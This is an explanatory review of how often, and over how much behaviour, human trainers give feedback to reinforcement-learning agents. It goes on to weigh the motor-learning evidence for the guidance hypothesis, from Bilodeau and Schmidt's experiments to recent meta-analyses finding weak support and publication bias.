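# Feedback frequency and granularity in human training of learning agents

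## What do frequency and granularity of feedback mean when a person trains an agent?

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions and changes its behaviour through training. In many systems the training signal comes from a person, the trainer, who watches the agent and judges what it does. Feedback frequency is how often the trainer gives a judgement. Granularity is how much behaviour one judgement covers, which may be a single step, a segment of several steps or a whole attempt at the task. Frequency and granularity largely determine how much work the trainer does, and they affect what the agent can learn. Psychologists have studied feedback frequency in people since at least the 1950s, mostly with simple movement tasks. Some of that research led to the guidance hypothesis, the claim that frequent feedback improves performance during practice but worsens it once the feedback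 stops.

### The training loop

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a numerical score called a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic cycle. At each step, the agent observes the current state of its surroundings, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. The action leads to a new state, and the agent receives a reward that rates the action. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training updates the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

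One complete try at a task, from start to finish, is an attempt; papers usually call it an episode or a trajectory. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole attempt, not on any one step. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total for the attempt (its return) is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

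A programmer usually writes the reward function in advance. This is very hard to do well for a task such as helping in a household, so a person may have to supply the judgements instead. In the simplest arrangement, the person replaces the reward function. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid of tiles to a yellow goal, quickly and without touching the green tiles. After every move, the volunteer set a slider whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and the program recorded the setting as a number from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves because they wanted to study the trainers. In this example, the state is the tile the dog stands on, an action is a move to the next tile, an attempt is one walk to the goal, and every step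 receives a judgement.

Few tasks allow a trainer to give this much attention. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the person would have to respond at least once per attempt, that the agent would have to wait for each response, and that people struggle to give consistent numbers. The dominant approach now uses a reward model, a second program trained to predict human judgements, to score the agent in the person's place. The agent can then receive a reward at every step even if the trainer has judged only a few hundred short clips, so anyone comparing studies has to count human judgements and rewards separately.

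### Forms of human feedback

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and found trainers using everything from buttons and sliders to gestures and facial expressions. The simplest feedback is a good/bad signal. In *Advise*, an algorithm that *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on, the trainer labels the agent's choice of action "right" or "wrong". The program keeps a tally of rights minus wrongs for each combination of state and action, and uses these tallies to adjust the policy directly. The agent learns from this signal whether an action was acceptable, but not how good it was or what the agent should have done instead.

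A numerical score adds degree, so it can distinguish a slightly poor move from a disastrous one. But the trainer has to use the scale consistently, so that a 20 early in the session means the same as a 20 an hour later. Comparisons avoid this difficulty because the trainer only picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. They are the usual form of feedback in training language models. Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons easier to give than ratings and less prone to inconsistency, but note that each answer carries little information. The trainer's choice would look the same whether both pieces of behaviour were excellent or both were terrible.

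In practice, a step label is a verdict or score on the smallest unit of behaviour, though lists of feedback types sometimes treat it as a separate form. Trainers may have more than two labels available. In one scheme that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the trainer can mark an action as good, bad, the final action that achieves the goal, or a final action that fails.

With a correction, the trainer starts from what the agent did and changes it, for example by pushing a robot's arm onto a better path. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses each form as a constraint on the reward, which makes the differences exact:

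- A score sets the reward of a piece of behaviour equal to a number.
- A comparison places the reward of one piece at or above that of another.
- A correction places the corrected version at or above the original.
- A demonstration, in which the trainer performs the task, places that performance at or above every alternative.

A correction, like a comparison, ranks one behavior above another, but the trainer supplies the better one, so the agent also learns in which direction to change. Corrections seldom come at regular intervals. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes a line of robotics research in which people intervene only when the robot has reached a problematic or unfamiliar state, and cautions that their interventions may not be optimal.

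Action advice is even more direct because the trainer names the action to take in a given state, but the trainer must know the right action. *CueLearner* (2025) proposes an intermediate form of feedback, a multiple-choice hint about how to improve an action. The hint is more informative than a score and doesn't require the trainer to work out the optimal action.

### Frequency, granularity and information

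"More feedback" can refer to at least four quantities, two of which are kinds of frequency. Absolute frequency is the number of times the learner receives feedback, and relative frequency is that number divided by the number of trials. *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) quotes these standard definitions from a 1984 review of knowledge of results (KR), the term in movement research for outside information, given after a movement, about how well it met its goal.

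Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, designed an experiment to separate absolute from relative feedback frequency. Forty-eight students practised moving a slide along a track in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group had 102 trials with feedback after each, another had 102 trials with feedback after every third, and the remaining group had 34 trials with feedback after each. The last two groups both received feedback 34 times, but at relative frequencies of 33% and 100%. They also unavoidably differed in how much they practised, because absolute frequency equals relative frequency multiplied by the number of trials. Lowering relative frequency while holding absolute frequency constant therefore requires more trials.

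The gap between the two frequencies is much wider for agents. In a test with five human volunteers, who answered using arrow keys, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports collecting 400 comparisons in total, at a rate of 20 per 10,000 training steps. That is a fair amount of work for five people, but it amounts to only one comparison per 500 steps.

Granularity is how much of the agent's behaviour each piece of feedback covers. Metz and colleagues distinguish single steps, segments, whole attempts and the agent's behaviour in general, and treat these as points on a continuous range. A person training a household robot might comment on one movement, the folding of one shirt or the whole afternoon's laundry, or might state a standing rule that shirts go on hangers. In research on language models, judging each reasoning step is called process supervision, and judging only the final answer is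 called outcome supervision.

Coarse judgements give the trainer more context, but the agent must then work out which steps deserve the praise or blame, a problem called credit assignment. Fine judgements make this easier but are tedious to provide. One way around this trade-off, cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, is for the trainer to cut a recording into good and bad stretches, so that a few cuts label every step.

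Judgements can also differ in how much information they contain, even when frequency and granularity stay the same. A coach who times every attempt at a movement can report "Your movement time was 3.7 seconds", report that the learner was one second too fast, or add an instruction to slow down by one second next time. One rough measure of this information is the number of possible answers. A yes/no verdict can carry at most one bit. A slider read in whole numbers from −50 to 50 has 101 positions and can carry at most about 6.7 bits, although an inconsistent trainer will convey much less.

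*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a mathematical setting in which granularity and the amount of information in each piece of feedback vary independently. Each attempt of H steps is divided into m segments of equal length, so m = H means feedback on every step and m = 1 means feedback on the whole attempt. For any m, the agent may receive either the sum of the rewards in the segment, S, with some random noise, or only a 1 or a 0. In the second case, the probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−S)), which is 50% when S = 0 and about 88% when S = 2.

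Silence complicates all of these counts, because a trainer who says nothing may be absent or satisfied. Marschall and colleagues discuss "bandwidth" feedback, which the learner receives only when the error exceeds a set tolerance. Silence then means that the movement was good enough, so every trial is judged even when the relative frequency of feedback is low. They make a similar point about summary feedback, which comes less often but gives the learner the result of every trial in a set once the set ends.

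The other complication is timing, which movement researchers vary separately from the amount and precision of feedback, according to Sousa and Bandeira's *Knowledge of Results Precision and Learning*. With agents, timing can also affect granularity by making it unclear which action the feedback is for. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, people react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event, and the robot they trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds. A trainer who meant to judge one action would therefore be responding to one the robot chose roughly 6 to 24 decisions earlier.

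### A worked example

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent attempts it 50 times, for 5,000 steps in total. A trainer who judges every step gives 5,000 judgements. A trainer who judges ten-step segments gives 500, and one who judges each attempt at the end gives 50. The relative frequency is 100% in all three cases if it is counted in the units the trainer judges. If it is counted in steps, the trainer who judges whole attempts gives feedback after only 1% of steps, even though each judgement covers all 100 steps of an attempt.

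Now suppose that the trainer has time for only 50 judgements. There are many ways to spend them.

| How the trainer spends 50 judgements | Unit judged | Steps covered | Share of such units judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict at the end of every attempt | Attempt | 5,000 | 100% |
| Every segment of five attempts | Segment | 500 | 10% |
| One segment in every attempt | Segment | 500 | 10% |
| One step in every attempt | Step | 50 | 1% |
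| Every second step of a single attempt | Step | 50 | 1% |

All the plans have the same absolute frequency, and those that judge segments also have the same granularity and relative frequency. Yet an agent that receives all its feedback in five attempts is in a different position from one that receives a little in each attempt. The trainer could also use fading, which means starting with frequent feedback and reducing it as the learner improves, for example by judging every segment of the first three attempts and then one segment in each of twenty later ones. The form of the judgement also matters. Fifty slider scores on whole attempts could carry at most about 333 bits, while a yes/no verdict on every segment could carry up to 500.

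*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats this kind of budget as a research problem in its own right. In its version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or attempts but is judged on all of them. One suggested experiment would test whether the agent can still learn nearly as quickly when it sees the reward on a random 10% of attempts, or five of the fifty above.

### Performance and learning

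A learner's performance while receiving feedback does not establish how much it has learned. Schmidt and Shapiro stress this point for people, whose improvement during practice may come from temporary effects that disappear when the feedback stops. They recommend a no-feedback test, in which the experimenter withholds feedback from every group, often after a delay, and then compares the groups. Many researchers still omit this test. In *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback on students' motor-skill performance*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled eleven studies of physical education and found a large average benefit after training, about 1.5 standard deviations, with extreme variation between studies. None of the pooled outcomes measured delayed retention or transfer to a new task, so they decline to infer any durable learning.

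An agent can stop receiving feedback because its trainer leaves. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* to explain why a missing reward differs from a reward of zero. When a human supervisor leaves, the agent no longer sees any reward, but the task is unchanged, and the supervisor would have given the same rewards as before.

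Testing an agent without its trainer is simple in principle. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms with a program acting as the teacher. Whenever the teacher reported a mistake, the agent undid its last action and tried another. This help may let an arm reach its target more often during training even if its policy has not improved. The researchers therefore tested the policy alone, with the teacher, the undoing of actions and further learning all switched off.

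The guidance hypothesis predicts that people who receive frequent feedback will do better during practice but worse when tested without it. The question here is whether agents show the same reversal when a trainer judges their behavior more often or in smaller pieces. Few of the researchers who have varied the feedback to agents set out to answer this question, so their results help answer it mainly when they also tested the agent without feedback.

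## What is the guidance hypothesis, and which experiments led to it?

The guidance hypothesis is that frequent feedback harms learning because learners come to depend on it. Knowledge of results (KR) shows learners how to change their next attempt, which keeps errors small during practice, but learners who can count on this help may not learn to perform without it. In the resulting pattern, called the guidance effect, learners perform better while they receive frequent feedback but worse on a later test without feedback. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the hypothesis in their 1984 review of KR, when the usual view was still that more feedback meant more learning.

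### The older view

Evidence supported the older view. Judd reported in 1905 that people who practised without knowledge of results (KR) did not improve (recounted in McKay, 2020, *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*). Thorndike's law of effect offered an explanation. He put KR in the same class as food for an animal, because both would strengthen the connection between a situation and a successful response (described in Reid and Bolton Swafford, 2020, *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Acquisition of Skills in Rats*). If so, a trial without feedback strengthens nothing, and a teacher should give feedback as often and as promptly as possible.

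Bilodeau and Bilodeau tested the value of such blank trials in 1958, in an experiment described in Kirazci's *Cognitive Learning Strategies to Mimic Knowledge of Results Manipulations* (1998). Each of the 273 participants practised a simple positioning movement and received KR ten times. The number of blank trials in between varied, so the relative frequency of KR was 10%, 25%, 33% or 100%. On the trials straight after KR, all four groups were almost equally accurate. People in the 10% group had made about 100 movements but were no better than people in the 100% group, who had made ten. Bilodeau and Bilodeau concluded that learning depends on the absolute frequency of KR and that its absence "does not usually signify anything at all".

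However, they had no retention test, so their results show how people performed during practice but not what they had learned. Williams (1992), in *Generalizability of the Guidance Hypothesis to a Brief Acquisition Phase*, explains that a retention test must also come late enough for the temporary effects of practice to fade. The length of the wait can change the result. McKay cites a review by Kantak and Winstein of experiments that tested people both immediately and a day later. Most often, the groups did not differ in the immediate test but did after 24 hours, probably because the memory of a movement continues to stabilise after practice, partly during sleep.

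Lavery had run a test of this kind in 1962. His participants practised propelling a ball over six days. One group received KR after every trial, another saw a graph of its results after every 20 trials, and a third received both. The group with only the summaries did worst in practice and best on tests without KR, which Lavery gave after four days, one month and three months. The group that received both had the same summaries, yet Schmidt and Shapiro report that it lost as much after practice as the group with KR on every trial. Immediate KR seems to have cancelled the benefit of the summaries, so that benefit did not come from extra information in them.

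Ho and Shea repeated the Bilodeau design in 1978 and added a no-feedback test. The 10% group kept its accuracy fairly well, and the 100% group got worse. Schmidt and Shapiro describe the advantage of low-frequency feedback in this line of work as marked, but Kirazci points out that the groups in Ho and Shea's test did not differ significantly. Schmidt and Shapiro also acknowledge that, because everyone received ten KRs, the 10% group had ten times as much practice as the 100% group, which alone could explain its better retention.

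Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter based their case on this small set of studies because few others on KR had used a no-feedback test. McKay calls their proposal "pre-theoretical" because it predicts which practice conditions will produce lasting skill but does not fully specify how they do so.

### Frequency and summaries in the army experiments

The US Army funded the experiments that Schmidt and Shapiro reported in 1988. It was interested because recruits get good feedback about each shot when they learn to shoot, but may later have to fire through smoke or dust that hides whether they have hit anything.

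The experiments measured two kinds of error. Bias is how far a person's average time is from the target, in either direction. Inconsistency is how much the person's times vary around their own average. With a target of 550 milliseconds, someone who takes 530 and then 570 has no bias but is inconsistent, while someone who takes 580 twice is consistent but has a bias of 30 milliseconds.

In the experiment with the 550-millisecond slide, two of the three groups of 16 students did the same 102 practice trials. Those with KR on every third trial made larger errors in practice than those who had it on all 102, and improved more slowly. Ten minutes after practice, the two groups were about equal. Two days later, the 33% group had slightly less bias, but the difference was far from significant. Schmidt and Shapiro called the trend "encouraging" and the support "only weak". "Only weak" is the fairer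 description, because the two groups with KR on every trial had been treated identically for the first 34 trials and still performed differently, which suggests how much chance could move the average of 16 people.

Still, removing two thirds of the feedback did not measurably harm retention, although the law of effect implies that it should have.

The experiment on summaries gave a clearer reversal. Seventy-two students practised the same kind of movement, now with a target of 1,000 milliseconds. After each trial the experimenter marked the student's time on a graph, and the student saw the graph after every 1, 5, 10 or 15 trials. Average bias during practice rose with the length of the summary, from 22.3 milliseconds to 31.8, 48.4 and 52.1. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ significantly. After two days the order had turned round. Students who had seen their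 result after every trial now had an average bias of 50.6 milliseconds, against 25.6 for those who had waited for 15 trials, and the other two groups fell in between. (One sentence in Schmidt and Shapiro's account attaches these two figures to the wrong groups. Their discussion gives the order described here, as do Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) in their journal article on summaries of the same four lengths.)

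The reversal was large, but the evidence for it was not strong, since the difference after two days only just passed the usual 5% threshold. It also appeared only in bias. Inconsistency on the delayed test was 24 milliseconds for the students who had seen every result at once and 21 for each of the other groups, which is not a reliable difference. Elsewhere in the report, Schmidt and Shapiro say that consistency is usually considered the more important sign of skill, and that a trial or two with feedback may be enough to remove a bias. A soldier whose aim has drifted could therefore recover quickly if someone reported where the shots were landing, but would be in trouble if nobody could.

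If the students had learned more from summaries during practice, the advantage should have appeared after ten minutes. It did not, so Schmidt and Shapiro favoured the explanation that all the groups had learned about equally well and that longer summaries made the skill more resistant to forgetting.

The guidance hypothesis predicts that retention should be best with an intermediate amount of KR, because a learner with hardly any KR has little basis for correcting large errors, and one with constant KR may come to rely on it. Schmidt and colleagues chose their four summary lengths to look for this inverted U, but retention kept improving up to the longest summary, so the best length for this simple task may have been 15 trials or more.

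### Fading and physical guidance

Winstein, who had begun studying relative frequency for her doctorate in the same laboratory, published three experiments with Schmidt in 1990. Participants had a harder task than a single timed slide. They had to reproduce a pattern of lever movements in 800 milliseconds, as Kirazci describes.

The first experiment compared KR on 100% and 33% of practice trials, then tested people with KR on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of trials. This design addressed a rival explanation, that people do best when the test resembles practice. If that explanation were sufficient, people who had practised with constant KR would do well with it and badly without it. The results did not follow this pattern. The two practice groups did not differ significantly overall, so less feedback had no detectable benefit or harm, as in the army experiment.

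The other two experiments faded KR from 100% of trials to 25%, for an average of 50%. People who practised this way did better on a delayed no-feedback test than people who had received KR on every trial. In the last experiment, they also did better on a test that included KR. The loss of feedback can't easily explain this last result, because the people who had practised with constant KR received it again on that test. The result suggests that they had learned the movement less well. The comparison can't separate the effect of fading from that of the lower average, since the faded groups had both.

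Reid and Bolton Swafford write that other researchers have often but not always replicated the benefit of 50% KR, and the first four experiments in Kirazci's thesis failed to replicate it.

KR guides a learner only by giving information, so a stronger form of guidance should produce stronger dependence. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) tested this prediction in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*. Participants practised moving to a target with either KR or physical guidance, which acts directly on the movement, at either a high or a faded frequency. The group given frequent physical guidance had the poorest retention of the four. On a transfer test, which measures how well people apply what they have learned under changed conditions, both high-frequency groups were the least accurate. The kind of help therefore mattered as well as its frequency. This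 result fits the idea of dependence better than an explanation based only on the amount of feedback, because physical guidance removes most of the error that a learner would otherwise notice and correct.

### Do learners stop checking their own errors?

One proposed mechanism is that frequent KR makes it unnecessary for people to judge their own movements. A learner who guesses the result from the sensations and sounds of the movement, and then hears the true result, can gradually learn what a correct movement feels like. This ability does little for performance while KR continues, but it becomes essential when KR stops, because a learner without it can drift away from the target and not notice.

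The summary experiment gives some indirect support. Its effect was on bias, the error that unnoticed drift would produce. During the delayed test, the students with 15-trial summaries also tended to improve from one block of trials to the next without feedback, while those who had seen their results after every 1 or 5 trials tended to get worse. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

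Schmidt and Shapiro then tried to manipulate error estimation directly, following a 1978 study by Hogan and Yanowitz. In that study, people who had to estimate their error before hearing it maintained their performance on a no-feedback test, while people who had not made estimates got worse. But the first group kept estimating during the test, so it was unclear whether estimating had improved their learning or was helping them at that moment.

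The new experiment removed this ambiguity. Sixty-four students made 120 practice movements with a target time of 1,000 milliseconds and heard their actual time nine seconds after each. Half of them had to guess the time before hearing it. For the tests, Schmidt and Shapiro split each half again into students who guessed and students who did not. Guessing made no clear difference during practice, but two days later, students who had guessed during practice had significantly less bias. When Schmidt and Shapiro analysed men and women separately, men who had not guessed had nearly twice the error of men who had, while there was essentially no difference among women.

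A second experiment, again with 64 students, shortened the target to 550 milliseconds. Schmidt and Shapiro expected a larger effect, because producing a fast movement is easier to separate from judging it. They found almost no effect. Average bias after two days was 45.4 milliseconds for students who had guessed in practice and 48.5 for those who had not. Men who had guessed showed lower error than men who had not (37.2 against 54.7), while women who had guessed showed higher error (53.5 against 42.3), a difference that no theory of error detection predicts.

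This is a failed replication, and Schmidt and Shapiro treat it as one. They suggest that the comparison may have been weak because, in a questionnaire after one experiment, most students who did not have to estimate their errors admitted that they had done so anyway. An instruction to estimate errors adds little if motivated people already do it spontaneously.

A better test would prevent people from estimating. Schmidt and Shapiro attempted this with 78 students by letting some of them read the timer the moment the movement ended, before they could judge it for themselves. For the others, a shield covered the timer for eight seconds, and half of them also had to guess their error. Students with instant KR improved fastest early in practice, but all three groups were equal by the second half. After two days without KR, the instant group had the largest bias and was the least consistent, with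 a variability of 167 milliseconds, against 142 for students who had only waited and 103 for those who had also guessed.

A repeat of the experiment with 60 students again found the largest bias in the instant group, at 120 milliseconds, compared with 78 for the students who guessed and 60 for those who only waited. Individual students varied so much that the difference was not significant, and this time guessing had no advantage over waiting. A later experiment by Swinnen and colleagues (1990) supports the basic finding. Williams reports that KR after eight seconds led to better learning than instantaneous KR in that experiment, mainly on tests after a long interval.

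Together, these experiments support the idea that feedback can come too soon more than the idea that forced estimation helps. They also show that feedback resembles reward only up to a point. Schmidt and Shapiro point out that delayed reinforcement seriously impairs learning in animals, whereas a delay of a few seconds helped their students.

Reid and Bolton Swafford found a related benefit in rats from giving feedback on only some trials. They trained 26 rats to press a left lever and then a right one. Lights and tones marked the result as correct or wrong on 0%, 67% or 100% of trials, depending on the group. After these signals stopped, the 67% group was more accurate than the 100% group. It had also been more accurate during training, so the groups' order did not reverse when the signals stopped. The rats still received other feedback in this final phase, because correct sequences earned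 food about half the time and errors brought a three-second timeout.

### Do learners correct too much?

Frequent feedback may also lead people to make needless corrections. No one can repeat a movement perfectly, so part of every error is random variation that will not recur. Someone who hears the exact result after every trial may try to correct this part too.

A small calculation shows the cost. Suppose that a learner is already aiming at the right time and that each movement misses it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If the learner leaves the aim alone, the errors keep that spread. If the learner instead shifts the aim after every trial by the full size of the last miss, each movement carries its own random error and the reverse of the one before. Writing eₜ for the random part of trial t, the error on that trial is now

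eₜ − eₜ₋₁

and its standard deviation is 20 × √2, or about 28 milliseconds. The corrections have made the learner about 40% less consistent. The average of 15 trials is a much better guide, because its random part has a standard deviation of only 20/√15, or about 5 milliseconds. A learner who waits for a 15-trial summary will mostly be correcting a real bias.

The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. In the summary experiment, students who saw each result immediately were the least consistent in practice, with a variability of 30.8 milliseconds compared with 26.0 to 28.5 in the other groups, though the difference was not significant. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that trial-by-trial changes made these students less consistent. Kirazci reads Winstein and Schmidt's experiments, together with work by Sherwood discussed below, as evidence that less frequent KR reduces variation from trial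 to trial.

However, overcorrection alone can't account for the guidance effect. A learner who hears no results has nothing to overcorrect, so the problem should disappear as soon as the no-feedback test begins. The explanation needs a further step, such as the claim that learners who change the movement after every trial never practise a stable version of it and so have less to remember. Those learners should then be less consistent on the delayed test, but the summary experiment found almost no difference in consistency there, which fits unnoticed drift better.

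### Feedback schedules based on the hypothesis

Researchers have derived several practice schedules from these ideas. All of them keep some guidance and leave the learner periods without it.

Fading gives most of the feedback at the start, when errors are large and the learner has little idea what a correct movement feels like. The later trials, with less feedback, then resemble the conditions in which the learner will perform. Someone must decide how fast to withdraw the feedback, and a fixed schedule such as Winstein and Schmidt's does not adjust to how quickly each person improves.

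Summaries give learners every result after a delay, so they separate the effect of waiting from the effect of missing information. They appealed to the army partly because they are easy to use in ordinary training. Schmidt and Shapiro did not know what summary length would suit more complex skills, or how long the benefit would last.

KR can be delayed by a few seconds, as in the experiments with the covered timer, or by trials, so that the learner hears the result of one attempt only after making several more. Both kinds of delay are meant to give the learner time for self-evaluation, and Schmidt and Shapiro warn that another activity during the delay could replace it. Williams describes mixed evidence. Shea and Upton (1976) found that making a similar movement during the delay impaired learning, while Lee and Magill (1983) found that extra activities hurt performance but not learning.

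A trainer can also keep KR frequent but ask learners to estimate their errors before they receive it. The army experiments gave this method little support, but McKay cites later work by Guadagnoli and Kohl (2001) in which people who received frequent KR learned more when they had to make these estimates.

Bandwidth feedback is given only when the learner's error exceeds a set limit, so it becomes rarer as the learner improves, without a preset schedule. In 1988 Sherwood had people practise bending the elbow in exactly 200 milliseconds. One group was told its time after every trial, and the others only when they missed the target by more than 5% (10 milliseconds) or 10% (20 milliseconds). According to Kirazci, the 5% group received feedback on 54.5% of trials and the 10% group on 31.4%. The groups did not differ significantly in bias during practice or on the later test, but the 10% group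 was more consistent on that test than the group that received feedback after every trial. This would be expected if a tolerance limit discourages people from correcting random variation.

The 10% group had also received less KR, so the benefit might have come from low frequency alone. Lee and Carnahan (1990), in *Bandwidth Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, tested this by pairing each person in a bandwidth group with a partner who received KR on the same trials, regardless of the partner's own error. This made the frequency and timing of feedback identical within each pair. The bandwidth learners made smaller and steadier errors during practice and were also more consistent on the retention test, so there was no trade-off between practice and retention. Only the bandwidth learners could take the absence of KR to mean that their movement was close enough.

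## Has the guidance hypothesis survived later tests?

Later research has not confirmed the guidance hypothesis as a general rule. The main evidence is *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 75 experiments with 2,228 participants to compare feedback after every trial with less frequent feedback. Reducing the frequency had no significant effect on performance during practice, on a no-feedback test soon afterwards, or on a delayed one.

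McKay and colleagues also tested directly for the reversal that the hypothesis predicts, but found no significant shift in favour of reduced feedback between practice and the delayed test, or between the immediate and delayed tests. They concluded that the effect, which textbooks present as a basic principle of motor learning, lacks robust evidence.

Feedback frequency may still matter. The results differed between experiments by more than chance would explain, and the estimates were very uncertain. Reduced feedback may have no effect, have a benefit too small for these experiments to detect, or help with some tasks and hurt with others.

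### How large could the effect be?

*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a conference abstract reporting an earlier, separate analysis, covers 37 studies with 1,145 participants. It measures effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Reduced feedback had an advantage of 0.06 on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed tests. An advantage of 0.21 is small. It means that a randomly chosen person who had practised with less feedback would do better than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time.

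The increase from 0.06 to 0.21 is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it was far from significant (p = .47). The data were also incomplete. Most of the 74 eligible articles lacked numbers the analysis needed, so the researchers asked the original authors for them and, where that failed, took measurements from published graphs.

Most individual experiments are far too small to detect an effect of this size. The 75 experiments in the 2022 meta-analysis had about 30 participants each on average. If one of them compared two groups of 15 and the true effect was 0.21, its power, or chance of producing a significant result, would be about 9%. Researchers would need about 360 people in each group to reach the usual target of 80%. McKay and colleagues used the spread of the published test results to estimate the actual average power at about 27%, with wide uncertainty.

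Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 15 people in each group, an observed difference has to be at least about 0.75 standard deviations to pass the 5% threshold, more than three times the assumed true effect. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will see large effects even when the true effect is small or absent.

### Missing results

Marschall and colleagues found direct signs of such a bias in the meta-analysis they carried out in 2001. They could include only 40 of the 84 relevant studies because the others left out too many of the necessary statistics. Among studies that measured performance during practice, 14 of the 25 included had significant results in the predicted direction, compared with 4 of the 43 excluded. On tests at least a day later, the counts were 15 of 25 and 4 of 23. Researchers had apparently reported their statistics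 more fully when the results supported the hypothesis.

Selective emphasis can have a similar effect within a single paper. Marschall and colleagues cite as an example a 1989 article by Wulf and Schmidt that reported 23 results. Six were significant, and only one of those matched the predicted reversal, but Wulf and Schmidt generalised from that one in their discussion.

Even the 40 included studies gave only weak support. People who received feedback on every trial were more accurate during practice, by 0.21 standard deviations, and less accurate at least a day later, by 0.22. Both differences were significant, but two or three additional studies with no effect would have brought both below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. Judging by the number of excluded studies, many more than three probably existed. The difference in consistency did not reverse, and people who had received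 feedback on every trial were more consistent on tests a few minutes after practice.

Marschall and colleagues then looked for the conditions under which accuracy did reverse. It reversed in laboratory tasks but not in sports tasks, and most clearly in experiments with more than 90 practice trials. The pattern was also clearer in studies they had rated methodologically poor than in those they had rated good, which should lower confidence in it.

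In most of the subgroups where the reversal appeared, the advantage of reduced feedback shrank between the early and late tests. Marschall and colleagues therefore suspected that people trained with constant feedback were simply unused to performing without it and soon adjusted. This explanation doesn't fit their overall averages well, since the advantage in accuracy rose from 0.15 on early tests to 0.22 on late ones.

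Their practical conclusion was "exoneration", meaning that teachers need not give feedback after every trial. This advice is useful even if reduced feedback has no benefit beyond saving effort. But supporting it requires evidence that the two schedules are about equally good, and a non-significant difference between small groups is poor evidence of equality. McKay recommends that researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the true effect is smaller.

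Many practitioners already give reduced feedback to avoid the dependence that the guidance hypothesis predicts. In interviews for *Vibrotactile Feedback Strategies for Trunk-Stabilizing Exercises in a Home-Based Scenario*, physiotherapists recommended reduced feedback partly so that patients would not come to rely on a feedback device.

Research on a related question shows how much publication bias can matter. Many experiments had suggested that people learn a movement better when they can make choices during practice, such as when to receive feedback. McKay combined 56 of them and found an average benefit of 0.43. The benefit was strong in published experiments and almost absent in unpublished ones. After a correction for selective publication, the estimate fell to 0.13, which was not significant. St. Germain (2025), in *Autonomy supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*,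 lists several large experiments that failed to replicate the benefit of choice. Many of them were preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their analysis before they saw the data. Feedback frequency does not seem to have been tested in a comparable series of large experiments.

### Individual experiments on both sides

McKay's thesis includes an experiment designed to test the guidance hypothesis against a newer theory that emphasises motivation. Participants made 50 practice golf putts towards a target from behind a curtain that hid where each ball stopped. Half heard the result of every putt. For the others, feedback faded from 80% of putts in the first block to 20% in the last, averaging 50%, much like the schedule that had worked for Winstein and Schmidt. Everyone returned the next day and putted without feedback.

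With 56 participants, those who had received constant feedback were slightly more accurate across the end of practice and the next day's tests (p = .049), whereas the hypothesis predicts they would be less accurate on the tests. The analysis adjusted for starting accuracy, because the constant-feedback group happened to start out much less accurate. Before adjustment, the two groups missed the target by about 31 and 33 centimetres on the next day's first test. McKay then recruited 16 more people and assigned them to groups using a method that tended to even out starting accuracy. With all 72 participants, the difference was no longer significant (p = .265). Neither analysis showed the reversal between practice and tests that the hypothesis predicts.

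Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that people become dependent on feedback only if they need it, and that these golfers may have relied on the feel of the stroke instead. McKay doubts this because accuracy improved sharply as soon as feedback began in the first practice block.

Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained 60 young adults to keep a seesaw platform level. Each group practised for twelve 30-second trials, with a screen showing people their balance in real time on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the trials. Only the 67% group was significantly better than its starting level both straight after practice and a day later, when nobody had feedback. The 100% group got worse between those two tests.

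Marco-Ahulló and colleagues regard this as support for the guidance hypothesis, which does predict an intermediate optimum. But no group differed significantly from any other on any of the tests. One group's improvement can be significant and another's not without the two improvements being reliably different. An overall analysis did find that the groups changed differently over time (p = .005), but it does not establish that 67% feedback is better than 100%. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, about six times the 0.21 in the conference abstract.

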